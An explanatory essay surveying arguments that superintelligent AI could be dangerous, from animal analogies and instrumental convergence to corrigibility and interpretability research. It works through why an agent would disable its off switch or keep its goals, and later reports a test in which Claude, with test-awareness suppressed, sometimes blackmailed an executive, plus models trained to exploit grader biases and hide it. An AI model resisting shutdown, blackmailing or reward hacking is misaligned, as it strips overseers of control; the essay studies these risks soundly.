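Power over a species also depends on the species. People have spent centuries trying to get rid of rats, yet rats live in almost every city on Earth. In *darwin among the machines*, the artist Joost Rekveld doubts that people are supreme on Earth at all. A threat also doesn't need to be intelligent. An Ebola outbreak in 2002 and 2003 killed about 5,000 gorillas in one part of the Republic of the Congo. So a superintelligence would not necessarily be dangerous just because it was intelligent, and a less intelligent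 machine could still be dangerous.

The biggest difference between the two cases is that gorillas did not build people, whereas engineers can decide what machine to build, test it and refuse to switch it on. Turing drew this contrast in 1950, when he compared training a machine to evolution, with the experimenter's judgement in place of natural selection. The engineers' control is the best reason to think the comparison with gorillas is too gloomy. But it helps only if they can choose a machine's aims as well as its abilities, and Hubinger conceded in September that Anthropic had no plan yet for doing this with a superintelligence.

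People's treatment of animals also varies too much to support the fourth premise as it stands. They eat chickens, poison rats, pay for dogs to have surgery and send armed rangers to protect mountain gorillas, depending on whether they find the animal tasty, troublesome, lovable or rare. So nobody can use the comparison to predict how a superintelligence would treat people without first settling what it would want from them. If it found people charming, it might keep them as pets, which some writers regard as a good outcome.

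Butler expected machines to be kind to people because they would need them, as people needed horses. His own example shows how that treatment can change. The United States had about 26 million horses and mules in the 1910s, but tractors and trucks replaced them, and by 1960 there were about three million. Farmers stopped breeding animals they no longer needed, though few had anything against their horses.

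Russell's version holds up better than Hinton's because he doesn't need to assume bad treatment. A spaniel and a chicken have very different lives, but neither has any say in how it lives. Russell could restate his argument as the claim that a far more capable machine would be able to decide what happens to people, however it chose to treat them.

### Safety and rank

People would lose their safety if the machines killed them, hurt them or left them to die. Even if nobody was harmed, people would lose their rank if they were no longer the most capable beings or the ones who decide. Writers in this tradition differ in how much they fear each loss.

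| Writer | Comparison | What is at stake |
|---|---|---|
| Butler's letter | Horses and dogs with kind owners | Rank, since people would be comfortable |
| The treatise in *Erewhon* | Domestic animals under an iron rule | Rank, which its writer would not give up for comfort |
| Turing | Pigs and rats that overtake people | Mainly rank, although he also mentions danger |
| Russell | Gorillas | Both, because safety would depend on the stronger party |
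| Hinton | Chickens | Mainly safety |
| Hendrycks | A species that loses to a fitter rival | Control of the future, and with it safety |

Nolan (2025), in *‘Godfather of AI’ says AI is like a cute tiger cub*, reports another of Hinton's animal comparisons, in which people should worry about the cub unless they know it won't turn on them when it grows up. A tiger is less intelligent than its keeper, so this fear is about safety, not rank. The show notes for The Diary Of CEO's *Godfather of AI* (2025), the interview with the chicken comparison, put Hinton's estimate of the chance that AI will drive people extinct at 20 per cent, and extinction is a more urgent worry than people's place in the hierarchy.

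People can also lose rank without being in any danger. In 2016 the program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best Go players in history, by four games to one. He retired three years later, saying that even if he became number one there was an entity that could not be defeated. Go went on as before, but the best human player was no longer the best player. Psychologists have run experiments on this kind of threat to people's sense of being special. Turing's remark about the power switch describes the same loss for a whole species. People can still turn the machine off, so they remain in charge, but they know that it thinks better than they do.

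Being outdone is therefore different from being ruled, although both are losses of rank. Minding the first can be dismissed as vanity, but the second matters even to people with no vanity at all. A tenant with a generous landlord may live happily for years at a low rent, but without a lease he could lose his home when the landlord's son inherits the house. Mountain gorillas are in a similar position. Their numbers have risen from a few hundred in the 1980s to more than a thousand because people decided to protect them, and people could decide otherwise. This dependence is why Russell puts supremacy and autonomy together. His argument does not depend on whether greater intelligence would give the machine any right to rule.

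In his 1950 paper on whether machines can think, Turing wrote that people who couldn't bear to be outdone by machines needed consolation more than refutation, and suggested that they might look for it in the transmigration of souls.

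## The machine that is indifferent to people

Many people who fear a superintelligence expect to have no more influence over it than horses had over the American farmers who replaced them with tractors. They think the machine could harm people without resenting its work or caring about its rank. It would have some aim of its own, and people would be in the way or made of something it could use.

In *The Singularity Controversy* (2016), a report for policymakers, the computer scientist Amnon Eden concludes that nearly all serious writers on the subject reject the idea of a robot uprising and think the danger is that a superintelligence would be indifferent to people. He points out that farmers keep pigs in cramped cages because people like bacon, and that hunters drove the sea mink to extinction though no one set out to.

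An indifferent machine takes much less explaining than a hostile one, which needs a history that accounts for its hostility. Ellison's story about AM was weakest on that history. The argument for an indifferent machine rests on the orthogonality thesis and instrumental convergence, an idea that began with the example of a chess-playing robot.

### The chess robot

The American computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2008) argues in *The basic AI drives* that a machine with a harmless goal could still do harm. He explains his reasoning in *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), a transcript of his lecture on the paper in Memphis. He defines an intelligent system as one that takes the actions most likely to achieve its goal, whatever that goal is and however engineers built the system.

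The robot's goal is to win games of chess. Economists would describe this goal with a utility function, a rule that scores every possible outcome, here by the number of games won. Omohundro uses an argument from economics to argue that a powerful machine would pursue its score consistently. Suppose a man prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. He will drive in circles, burning petrol, and anyone who notices can charge him a fee at each stop. A machine that could inspect and rewrite its own program would have reason to find and remove such faults.

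Because the robot is scored only on its chess games, it has a reason to stop anyone from unplugging it, since it would then win no more games. It also has a reason to acquire computing power, which would improve its play, and money, which would buy chess books and tutors. It has a reason to resist being made to play checkers as well, because it would then play less chess. Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, argues that if the robot expects a roboticist to keep trying to unplug it, it has a reason to kill him, since its score doesn't penalize murder. He compares the result to "a paranoid human sociopath fixated on chess".

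Omohundro (2016) says in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* that his nine-year-old nephew had no trouble following this argument, while adults had stood up at his lectures, red-faced and screaming. The conclusion does follow from the premises, but the adults could reasonably have asked whether anyone would build a machine that fits them. The chess program on a phone doesn't try to stop its owner from closing it, because it only chooses moves in a game that doesn't include the phone. Omohundro's robot, however, has a goal that concerns the world, and it understands that it is part of that world.

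He called the robot's tendencies "drives", meaning that they will be there unless something explicitly counteracts them. The word has caused confusion because it suggests an urge. Bostrom later pointed out that nobody has a drive to fill in a tax return, but people do it because failing to would interfere with nearly everything else they want. On this view, a machine could protect itself without a survival instinct. This matters because one common reply to the fear is that only evolution produces such instincts.

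### Why intelligence would not cure it

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argues that a mind could have almost any final goal, however intelligent or unintelligent it was. He calls this the orthogonality thesis. If it is right, a machine clever enough to outwit its makers could still value winning a game of chess above a human life.

He begins by correcting the reader's sense of how much minds can differ. The philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill seem very different, but their brains were nearly identical, and all human minds would form a small cluster among the possible ones. He borrows an example from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI risk, about pulp magazine covers that showed a giant insect carrying off a woman in a torn dress. The artists had assumed that an insect would find her attractive.

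Bostrom then defines intelligence as skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. That skill can serve any end, so having more of it does not favour one end over another. One objection is that a very intelligent machine would learn what is morally right and therefore do it. David Hume, the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher, held that belief alone never moves anyone to act without some desire. If Hume was right, the objection fails. Bostrom doesn't rely on this, though. He says that even if some beliefs can motivate by themselves, a strong enough desire might outweigh them, or a highly intelligent machine might never acquire them.

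Bostrom also considers a man imagined by the philosopher Derek Parfit. The man cares about his future in the ordinary way, except that he never minds pain that will come on a future Tuesday. He would choose agony on a Tuesday over a mild ache on a Wednesday. Parfit thinks the man is irrational. Bostrom leaves that open, because the man could still be an excellent planner, for example by booking all his dental work for Tuesdays.

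Bostrom lists some limits to the orthogonality thesis. A very simple machine couldn't hold a very complicated goal, and a machine that strongly wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. The more important limit is that the thesis concerns only what is possible. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, complains that people defend the thesis as a claim about possibility and then use it as a claim about likelihood. The complaint is fair, because the mere possibility of a superintelligence that is indifferent to people is a poor reason to expect one.

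In 2012, Bostrom suggested that a machine that cares only about the digits of pi would probably be easier to build than one with human values. It was natural then to imagine programmers writing a machine's goal by hand, and a goal about pi is easier to specify than one about kindness. Today's systems learn largely from human writing, so the comparison is less obvious.

### Paperclips

Bostrom thinks people could predict some of what a superintelligence would do even if almost any goal is possible, because certain intermediate aims help with nearly every goal. He names five and admits exceptions to each.

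| Intermediate aim | Why it helps with most goals | When it might not |
|---|---|---|
| Staying in operation | The machine can work on its goal only while it exists | An exact copy could carry on the work |
| Keeping its present goal | A later version with another goal would neglect this one | Partners might trust it more if it came to value keeping promises |
| Becoming more intelligent | It would make better decisions | It can get good advice cheaply from others |
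| Better technology | It could do more with the same materials | The technology costs more than it would bring in |
| More resources | Almost everything takes matter, energy and time | Rivals have already claimed what there is |

His example of the third exception is the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself there for life and digests part of its brain.

The best-known illustration of the argument predates the paper. In a 2003 passage that Eden quotes, Bostrom imagined well-meaning programmers who mistakenly produce a superintelligence whose top goal is manufacturing paperclips. It turns the Earth into paperclip factories and then expands into space.

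At first, the machine would please any factory owner by cutting waste, negotiating a better price for wire and opening a second plant. But its goal sets no limit on the number of paperclips, so it would go on to look for more metal, including the metal in cars and bridges. People would object and try to turn it off, which would mean fewer paperclips. In a line that has become a slogan, Yudkowsky wrote that the machine neither hates nor loves you, but "you are made out of atoms which it can use for something else".

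Bostrom chose paperclips because no one could mistake the goal of making them for malice, and nobody expects an actual paperclip disaster. A more modest order would not necessarily help. A machine told to make exactly 32 paperclips could make them, count them again to be sure, and then build better instruments to check the count. Each check would add less certainty than the one before, but if checking used up nothing the machine valued, it would have no reason to stop.

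While the machine is weak, its best plan may be to cooperate, because people supply the wire and could switch it off. Bostrom warns that if the machine came to expect more output from destroying humanity than from cooperating with people, its behaviour "would instantly take a sinister turn", even though its goal had not changed. Years of good conduct would therefore be weak evidence about what it would do once it no longer needed anyone.

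### What the off switch is worth

Whether a machine resists being switched off can depend on how it scores outcomes. Suppose it gets 100 points for finishing a task and nothing if people switch it off first, which has a probability of 0.1. If it leaves the switch alone, its expected score is 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 0 = 90 points. If it disables the switch, the effort takes away 2 points but it is certain to finish, so its score is 100 − 2 = 98, and a machine that chooses the higher score will disable the switch.

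The machine's choice doesn't involve fear, and the people don't have to be especially quick to use the switch. If disabling the switch means a loss of 2, the machine does better to disable it whenever the chance that they will use it is above 2 per cent. Locks and guards would help by raising the loss, since at any loss above 10 the machine does better to leave the switch alone. But a more capable machine would lose less in getting past the same lock.

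Now suppose that being off is also worth 100 points to the machine.

| Choice | If being off is worth 0 | If being off is worth 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the switch alone | 90 | 100 |
| Disable the switch | 98 | 98 |

The preference reverses, as it would with any score for being off above 80, because at 80 both choices come to 98. So the machine's resistance results from the score that somebody, or some process, gave to being off. Omohundro allowed for this when he said the drives would appear unless something counteracted them.

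It is hard to decide how many points a machine should get for being switched off so that it won't resist. *Corrigibility*, a 2015 paper by Yudkowsky, Nate Soares and two colleagues, examined this problem and took its title from a word for a machine's willingness to let people correct it. If being off is worth even slightly more than finishing the task, the machine gains by provoking people into pressing the switch. If the two are worth exactly the same, the machine loses nothing when the switch breaks, so it has no reason to repair it or to fit one to any new machine it builds. It also has no more reason to start work than to press the switch itself, unless it gets the points only when people press it. The number of points would have to be right, and stay right as the value of the task changed.

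### Goals that nobody chose

All of this assumes that engineers can write the scores. Yudkowsky and Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, deny this in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They expect a superintelligence built with methods like today's to kill everyone, whoever builds it.

Their case begins with how companies make AI systems, which they describe as growing them. A language model is an enormous collection of numbers that turns a piece of text into a prediction of what comes next. During training, a program repeatedly compares the model's predictions with the real text and adjusts every number slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. Later rounds reward answers that people approve of. Engineers understand how these adjustments work, but they can't tell from the finished numbers what the system is trying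 to do.

Training rewards behaviour, and many different aims can produce the same behaviour during training. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this with evolution. Natural selection rewarded our ancestors only for leaving descendants. It gave them a liking for sex and sweet food, rather than a constant concern with descendants, because those likings led to descendants often enough on the savannah. Once people had laboratories, they invented contraceptives and sucralose, a sweetener with almost no food value. An observer of early humans could have known exactly what selection rewarded and still not have predicted sucralose.

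They expect something similar from a machine that companies train to be helpful. It would end up with aims that went along with helpfulness during training. Once it could choose freely, it would satisfy those aims in ways that look odd to us, much as people satisfy an evolved taste for sugar with sucralose, and doing so would probably not involve keeping people alive. In this 2025 version of the paperclip story, the machine's goals come out of training, whereas in the 2003 version the programmers wrote the wrong goal.

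Like Russell's gorilla comparison, this one is weak because engineers can test what they build and evolution couldn't. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that the tests take place while the machine is too weak to do much harm, but the case that matters comes when it is strong enough to win, and people would not get a second try. That is a good reason to distrust the tests, but it doesn't show that they will fail. Against the sucralose example, most people still want children even though they have contraceptives, so their desires still roughly match what evolution selected for.

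Whether roughly the right goals are good enough depends on what a machine would do if it cared a little about people and far more about other things. The Earth catches less than a billionth of the Sun's light, so such a machine would give up almost none of that light by sparing it. In a 2024 essay, Yudkowsky replied that Bernard Arnault, then worth about 170 billion dollars, would not hand a stranger 77 dollars just because the sum was the same tiny fraction of his fortune. This is a good reply to anyone who hopes a wholly indifferent machine would be generous, but a weaker one if the machine has even a faint liking for people, since many billionaires do give away a few millionths of their money. The two men's certainty has the least support at the step from "its goals will not be the ones we wanted" to "everyone dies."

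### What random goals would imply

Some philosophers doubt that catastrophe would follow even if nobody chooses the machine's goals. In *Instrumental Divergence*, J. Dmitri Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia, whose desires are chosen at random from all possible desires, and works out what she would probably do.

Bostrom argues that certain things would be useful for the machine to have, and infers that it will probably try to get them. Gallow replies that a billion dollars would help him with his own projects, yet he is not at all likely to try to become a billionaire, because it would take too much time and he would probably fail. Thorstad, in *What power seeking theorems do not show*, also distinguishes between something being useful to a machine and the machine being likely to pursue it. If Sia wanted only to bring someone a quart of milk as fast as possible, taking over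 the world first would delay the delivery.

Gallow then gives every way the world could turn out a random score, independent of all the others. Sia chooses whichever act has the highest expected score. Given any two acts, such as seizing the power station and dancing the Macarena, she is equally likely to prefer either one.

With three or more options, some biases appear, including one towards acts that leave less to chance. The value of an act with a certain outcome is like a single roll of a die, while the value of an act with many possible outcomes is like the average of many rolls, which usually falls near the middle. The single roll is therefore more often the highest (and more often the lowest). The effect can be small. In the case Gallow illustrates, three acts that differ in this way have chances of about 38, 33 and 29 per cent of ranking highest.

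Another bias favours acts that keep choices open. Suppose Sia sees a new prize each day and can either take it, which ends the game, or wait. With ten prizes and random tastes, the first is her favourite only one time in ten, so she usually waits. For a similar reason, she tends to keep her desires as they are, since changing them would leave her later choices to a self with different desires.

This last result supports one item on Bostrom's list. Gallow finds no such support for survival, more intelligence, better technology or more resources, and he warns that a preference for keeping choices open does not imply a preference for survival. He gives the example of a Sia offered a game of Russian roulette. Declining ends the game at once, but if it plays and survives, it may stop or play again. A Sia with random desires will probably play, because playing leads to more choices. One outcome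 can also be more likely than another without being likely. Someone asked for a number between one and a billion is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but will almost certainly say neither.

His critics have two good replies. First, he compares single plans, whereas Bostrom's claim is about what many plans have in common. Any two routes out of a valley may be equally popular even if nearly all of them cross the same bridge. If most of the best plans for most goals begin with getting more computers, a machine with an unknown goal will probably get more computers. Second, real desires are not scattered like the ones in Gallow's argument. Someone who is pleased by one paperclip is normally pleased by two, so similar outcomes should have similar scores.

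Gallow accepts that the spread of desires he assumes is the right place to object, and has asked his critics which spread they would use instead. The question is hard for both sides because engineers don't choose a machine's goals at random. For the sake of argument, Gallow sets aside the possibility that a machine trained for a task would mostly want to do that task, or would have no desires at all. His result seriously weakens the claim that a superintelligence would be dangerous whatever it wanted, but does much less to weaken the claim that a machine with large ambitions for the physical world would be dangerous. He concludes that only research into the desires such systems are likely to have can settle how worried to be.

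Even goal preservation, the item that Gallow does not reject, is disputed. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, argue that pursuing a goal does not oblige anyone to keep it. A man who plans to run a marathon in May and loses interest in March has not failed to take the means to any goal he has, because he no longer has that goal. That seems right about the man in March. But if he had known in January that a friend would talk him out of the race, and had wanted to run it badly enough, he would have avoided the friend. A machine that plans ahead could treat engineers who might change its goals the same way.

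### One word, two meanings

Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon's *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (2021) sets out the argument for existential risk as two premises: a superintelligence is a realistic prospect and would escape human control, and any level of intelligence can go with any goal. Müller and Cannon accept both premises but deny that they can be combined, because they think "intelligence" has a different meaning in each, as "banks" does in "banks lend money" and "a river has two banks".

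Müller and Cannon say that people who argue a superintelligence would escape control have in mind general intelligence, like that of humans but greater. The orthogonality thesis is about instrumental intelligence, which is skill in reaching a goal that something else has supplied. An agent with general intelligence can think about its goals as well as pursue them. People brought up to count grains of sand, for example, could ask whether it was worth doing and stop. Müller and Cannon doubt that a machine with only instrumental intelligence would threaten the human species. AlphaGo and its successor AlphaZero are highly skilled at board games but have no information about anything else, and it is hard to see how they would act outside those games.

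A machine that reflected on its goal would need something to judge it by. People who give up a bad ambition usually do so because they care about other things too, such as their children or their reputation. A machine that cared only about counting sand would judge a new goal by whether adopting it would get more sand counted, and no new goal would. Reflection would help a machine that already had some decent values. Müller and Cannon would have a stronger case if there are moral truths that any sufficiently good reasoner must both see and obey, but philosophers have disputed that for centuries. Even if such truths exist, Bostrom argues, a machine might plan superbly while lacking whatever faculty grasps them.

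AlphaGo shows that narrow systems are safe in this respect, but not that instrumental intelligence in general is. Müller and Cannon suspect that a machine able to plan in the wide world would have to understand people, including their ethical reflections. It probably would, but a confidence trickster also understands conscience and uses that understanding to exploit people. They grant that a purely instrumental system could cause very great damage if people designed or used it badly. Someone who fears the paperclip factory might feel that this concedes most of the dispute.

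### Whether such a machine would be stupid

In *Enlightenment Now* (2018), the psychologist Steven Pinker raises an objection that most people think of for themselves. He finds it absurd that a machine could be brilliant enough to rearrange matter yet wreck the world over a misunderstanding. Real intelligence, he argues, includes working out what people mean and balancing conflicting goals. He also doubts that engineers clever enough to build such a machine would put it in charge without testing it.

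The argument that a superintelligence would understand its instructions is a convincing answer to the story of a machine that takes an order too literally. Current chatbots already give sensible answers about office suppliers when asked how to get more paperclips, and a superintelligence would understand requests better than any machine before it.

The argument Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Soares make holds even if the machine knows what its makers meant, because it may not care. A couple using contraception may know from reading Darwin that sex evolved for reproduction, and they don't feel they have made a mistake. A tax lawyer who finds a loophole usually understands what the legislature intended better than most of the people who voted for the law. Calling the paperclip machine stupid means judging its goal by human standards, which it has no reason to care about.

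Pinker's remark about testing is harder to dismiss, because it concerns the engineers. How reassuring it is depends on whether testing a machine that still needs people can show what it would do once it no longer needed them.

### Nothing to appease

Many readers find this machine more frightening than one that hates them. An enemy is at least thinking about you, and you can apologise to him, surrender, or try to find out what he wants. Radius, Čapek's resentful robot, had demands, and in principle the managers could have met some of them. The paperclip machine has no complaint against anyone. There is also something humiliating in the idea that the human race might end as a side effect of making something as trivial as paperclips.

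People may still have something to bargain with when a machine is indifferent to them. A company that builds a dam pays the villagers in the valley for their houses because its directors care about the courts, even if they don't care about the villagers. Omohundro describes cases in which a purely self-interested machine would agree to change its goals. A poor one might do it for payment, as a person might wear an advertisement, and a defeated one might give up some of its goals to avoid destruction. In all his cases, somebody else has something that the machine needs or fears.

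People could make a deal with an indifferent machine, but it would last only as long as they had something to offer or threaten it with. A friend, or even an enemy who has come to respect them, may keep a promise that no longer benefits him. The worry that an indifferent machine wouldn't is the best-founded part of the fear, and it's why several of those who hold it work on giving machines good aims and have little faith in treaties with them.

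A machine indifferent to people might kill them without their ever learning why, but unlike one that hated them, it would have no reason to make them suffer. In Harlan Ellison's "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream", the computer AM hates people and tortures the last few survivors, who would have preferred a machine that only wanted to make paperclips.

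## The mind whose motives cannot be read

Readers of the paperclip story know from the start what the machine wants, but the people in the factory would have to guess it from its behavior. Many writers think people would be in the same position with any superintelligence, and that this alone is a good reason to fear one. They make at least four different claims, and each could be true without the others.

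| What people couldn't tell | A familiar likeness | What might help |
|---|---|---|
| The machine's moves, though they know its goal | A beginner playing chess against a master | Not much, but people could often predict the result |
| Its goal, because it is too strange to grasp | A dog watching its owner vote | Perhaps nothing |
| Its goal, because the mechanism doesn't display it | A complete wiring diagram of a stranger's brain | Better instruments |
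| Its goal, because the machine hides it | An embezzler with tidy books | Evidence that doesn't depend on the machine's word |

### The chess player

A beginner who plays against Stockfish, a chess program stronger than any human, knows that it is trying to win. She can't always predict its next move, because if she could, she would play as well as it does. But she can safely predict that she will lose. Yudkowsky has often used chess to make this point.

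In a 2019 paper, *Unpredictability of AI*, Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, offers a proof that nobody can consistently predict the actions of a system smarter than they are, even if they know its final goals. He argues that a person who could predict a superintelligence's actions could make every decision it makes, and so would be as intelligent as it is. This contradicts the definition of a superintelligence as more intelligent than any person.

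The proof applies to someone who tries to predict the machine's decisions by reasoning alone. Without being any cleverer, she could instead run a second copy of the machine on the same input and see what it did. The proof also rules out only perfect prediction, so some decisions may still be predictable, just as anyone can foresee that a grandmaster will take an undefended queen.

How much this kind of ignorance matters depends on the machine's goal. A patient doesn't know where the surgeon will cut, but she isn't troubled because she knows what he is trying to do. People whose aims conflicted with the machine's would be much worse off, since they would have to guard against moves they couldn't think of.

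The historian Yuval Noah Harari says that "AI" should stand for "alien intelligence". In *Nexus* (2024) he explains that he means it makes decisions in ways foreign to people. One of his examples is the 37th move of AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol. Commentators took the move for a mistake, and AlphaGo estimated that a human would play it one time in ten thousand, but it helped to win the game. Still, nobody watching doubted that AlphaGo was trying to win. The example is good evidence that a machine's moves can be foreign to people, but the word "alien" suggests that its goals would be foreign too, and that claim needs separate evidence.

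### The ocean and the lecturer

The best-known story about a goal people cannot grasp is *Solaris* (1961), by the Polish novelist Stanisław Lem. For about a century, scientists have studied an ocean that covers a distant planet and seems to be a single living thing. It throws up enormous structures and dissolves them, and the scientists have filled libraries with theories about why. After researchers on the planet's station bombard the ocean with X-rays, each of them receives a visitor made from his own memories. For Kris Kelvin, a psychologist, the visitor is his wife, who killed herself years before. Neither Kelvin nor the reader ever learns whether she is a gift, a punishment, an experiment or a reflex.

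Lem's *Golem XIV*, which he completed in 1981, is about a computer that the American military builds to plan wars. It loses interest in war and lectures to scientists on human evolution and the limits of human reason. The scientists can follow much of what it tells them but still don't know what it wants. According to the book's fictional foreword, it has no character of its own and can take on any personality to talk to people. A more advanced machine, Honest Annie, doesn't talk to people at all. In the end Golem falls silent too, and people argue about why.

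When Vernor Vinge was a young writer, he proposed a story about a superhumanly intelligent hero to the editor John W. Campbell, who replied that neither Vinge nor anyone else could write it. Hipple (2020), in *Encounters with Emergent Deities*, quotes a 2012 lecture in which Vinge said that once the top players are superhumanly intelligent, "there's a lot of stuff that's not understandable any more to normal humans". Hipple concludes that any story about such a world has to be about what its arrival is like for people. In *A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992), Vinge had taken another approach. The novel's laws of physics confine superhuman minds, which lesser beings treat almost as gods, to the outer parts of the galaxy.

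Vinge's limit applies to both the actions and the goals of a superintelligence. His difficulty in imagining such a mind reflects the limits of writers, but it deserves some weight because few people have tried harder to do it.

The physicist David Deutsch takes the opposite view in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). He calls people "universal explainers" and argues that a creature able to build new explanations out of old ones can come to understand anything that can be understood, given enough time and memory. On this view, a person who doesn't understand a machine's goal can start learning about it, whereas a dog can't learn about elections. If Deutsch is right, a superintelligence could be far ahead of people and they could still come to understand it.

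People may not have enough time, though. An explanation that takes a thousand years to learn would be little use to someone who has to decide this week whether to switch the machine off.

A strange goal can also be easy to understand. Bostrom's machine, for example, cares only about the digits of pi, and a child could understand that. A goal would be completely beyond people only if it involved ideas they couldn't form even with help. That is possible, but a novel can't show that it is likely. If the machine's aims are beyond us, we have no more reason to expect extermination than kindness. Only an argument meant to apply to almost any goal, such as instrumental convergence, would still give a reason for fear.

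### The smiley face

Engineers know far more about the insides of a language model than anyone knows about a living brain. They can print out every one of its billions of numbers. But none of those numbers is labeled as a goal, and Yudkowsky and Soares argue that training can produce goals nobody chose. A model's goal could therefore be hard to identify even if it was simple and the model was not hiding anything.

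The most famous picture of this opacity is a joke that a Twitter user called Tetraspace drew in December 2022. It shows two shoggoths, the shapeless many-eyed monsters of H. P. Lovecraft's *At the Mountains of Madness* (1936). One stands for GPT-3, an early language model from OpenAI. The other stands for the same model after OpenAI trained it on people's ratings of its answers, and differs only in wearing a small smiley-face mask.

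The picture spread among AI engineers in early 2023, especially after Microsoft's Bing chatbot told the journalist Kevin Roose that it loved him and that he should leave his wife. When Roose wrote about the meme in May, Tetraspace told him that the shoggoth stood for something that thinks in a way people don't understand, and that Lovecraft's monsters are dangerous because they are indifferent.

The meme combines several separate claims. Later training can change how a model talks while leaving much of what lies underneath intact, as the meme implies, but it is less clear that what lies underneath is a monster, or that it has goals at all. The mask also suggests deceit, although in the drawing the engineers put it there. Lovecraft's shoggoths were servants that had rebelled against their makers, so the meme also evokes the older story of the uprising.

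Most Americans don't picture AI this way. *From tools to thieves* (Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues, 2025) analysed nearly 12,000 completions of the sentence "AI is like", collected between May 2023 and August 2024. Common answers included a tool, a brain, a thief and a god. Overall, the answers portrayed AI as warm and competent, and the degree to which they portrayed it as human-like, measured with a language model, rose by 34 per cent over the period. This doesn't show who is right, since the public mostly uses models that have been trained to be friendly, while some engineers have worked with them before that training.

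In his Berkeley talk *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2025) recalls that as a child he saw frightening shapes in his dark bedroom, then turned on the light and found they were clothes on a chair. With AI, he says, people turn on the light and find "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine". Like Yudkowsky and Soares, he thinks engineers grow such systems more than they make them.

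Clark offers two kinds of evidence. One is that newer models increasingly behave as though they know they are AI systems or are being tested. He says his argument holds whether this is real self-awareness or odd play-acting, because either way something complicated is happening inside the models that nobody can fully explain or predict. This is sensible, since engineers have a problem when they can't explain a system's behavior, whether or not the system is self-aware. But it doesn't support the word "creature", which suggests much more than an unexplained mechanism.

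His other evidence is from 2016, when an OpenAI program playing a boat racing game steered in circles, repeatedly catching fire, because hitting the same targets scored more points than finishing the race. He thinks today's language models have the same trouble with rewards that only roughly match what people want. The boat is a good example of a badly chosen goal but a poor example of a mysterious creature, because the engineers had set the goal themselves and the scoring explained its behavior.

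### What researchers can read

Clark ends by hoping that people will keep the light on, and some of his colleagues are trying to help them see AI more clearly. Their field, interpretability, tries to work out what a model is doing from its internal numbers. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) looked inside Anthropic's Claude for words that it was ready to say but hadn't said.

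A language model processes text in layers. Each layer updates a long list of numbers, called an activation, for every word or word fragment. The researchers calculated how much a small change in each number would affect the model's tendency to produce each word in its vocabulary, at that point or later in the text. They averaged the results over a thousand passages, because a pattern may lead to a word by chance in a single passage. The method is called the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, after the mathematical term for a table of such effects.

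As an invented example, suppose an activation has only two numbers, 2 and 1. On average, adding one to the first raises the score of "spider" by 3 and of "ant" by 1, while adding one to the second raises "ant" by 2 and leaves "spider" unchanged. The score for "spider" is then 2 × 3 + 1 × 0 = 6 and the score for "ant" is 2 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 4, so "spider" ranks first. The real lens scores the whole vocabulary this way, producing a ranked list of words at each layer.

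The ranked list could be a by-product with no effect on the model's answers, so the researchers tested it by changing the model's internal patterns. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a plain-language summary, describes a test in which Claude was asked for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The lens showed "spider", a word that appeared in neither the question nor the answer, and Claude answered 8. When the researchers replaced the pattern for "spider" with the pattern for "ant", Claude answered 6. Swapping "France" for "China" changed its answers about the capital, language, continent and currency to the correct ones for China.

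The researchers also tested whether the part of a concept's pattern that the lens could describe was the part that affected Claude's answers. This part made up only 6 or 7 per cent of the pattern's variation. They asked Claude to think of something, such as a sport, and then replaced one part of the pattern with the matching part for another example. Replacing the part the lens could describe put the new word among Claude's five most likely answers in 59 per cent of trials. Replacing the rest did so in only 5 per cent.

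Neel Nanda, who leads a team at Google DeepMind that studies language models in this way, repeated the core experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B, a model whose weights anyone can download. He reports the results in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), a set of outside opinions that Anthropic invited. His result matters because the original researchers were examining their own employer's models, and he works for a competitor.

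### Thoughts that never reach the page

If a machine hid its aims, most ordinary ways of discovering them would fail, because they rely on what the machine does and says. Developers often monitor models by reading the reasoning they write out before answering, but researchers have reported that this has become less reliable with newer models. Tools that measure a model's internal activations don't depend on what it writes.

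Gurnee and colleagues tried their lens on a well-known blackmail test. Claude Sonnet 4.5, acting as an email assistant, learns that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut Claude down that day. Before Claude had written anything, the lens showed "leverage" at the emails about the affair, "survival" at the news of the shutdown, and "fake" and "fictional" early on. Claude had apparently recognised the test. It did not attempt blackmail in any of 180 runs.

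The researchers then removed the patterns for "fake", "fictional" and about two dozen related words and fragments. Claude called the situation a test in its written reasoning in 3 per cent of runs, down from 71 per cent, and attempted blackmail in 13 of the 180 runs. So part of its good behaviour had depended on its suspicion that the situation was not real. In most of the altered runs, though, it still refused, often reasoning that blackmail is wrong.

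The same test shows how easily someone could misread the lens. Just before Claude began its reply, the list included "threatening", "assassination" and "murder". Anyone who took these words for a plan would have been wrong in all 180 unaltered runs. A person reading a thriller can have the same words in mind without wanting to kill anyone.

Trials on models with planted goals are more informative, because the researchers know what they should find. An Anthropic team had trained a model to exploit supposed biases in the programs that grade AI answers, and to hide that it was doing so. The lens showed "reward" and "bias" at the start of the model's replies even when the question was 17 times 23. Neither word appeared on any prompt in a comparison model without the planted goal.

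That is a success, but on an easy case. The planted goal was about rewards and biases, which already have names, and a goal that arose by accident in training might have none. Another result is harder to interpret. In a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks, the researchers found "fake", "secretly" and "fraud" at the start of ordinary replies. But these words were already prominent after the model had trained on documents about cheating, before it had practised cheating. The lens may have detected an intention, or only the content of the documents.

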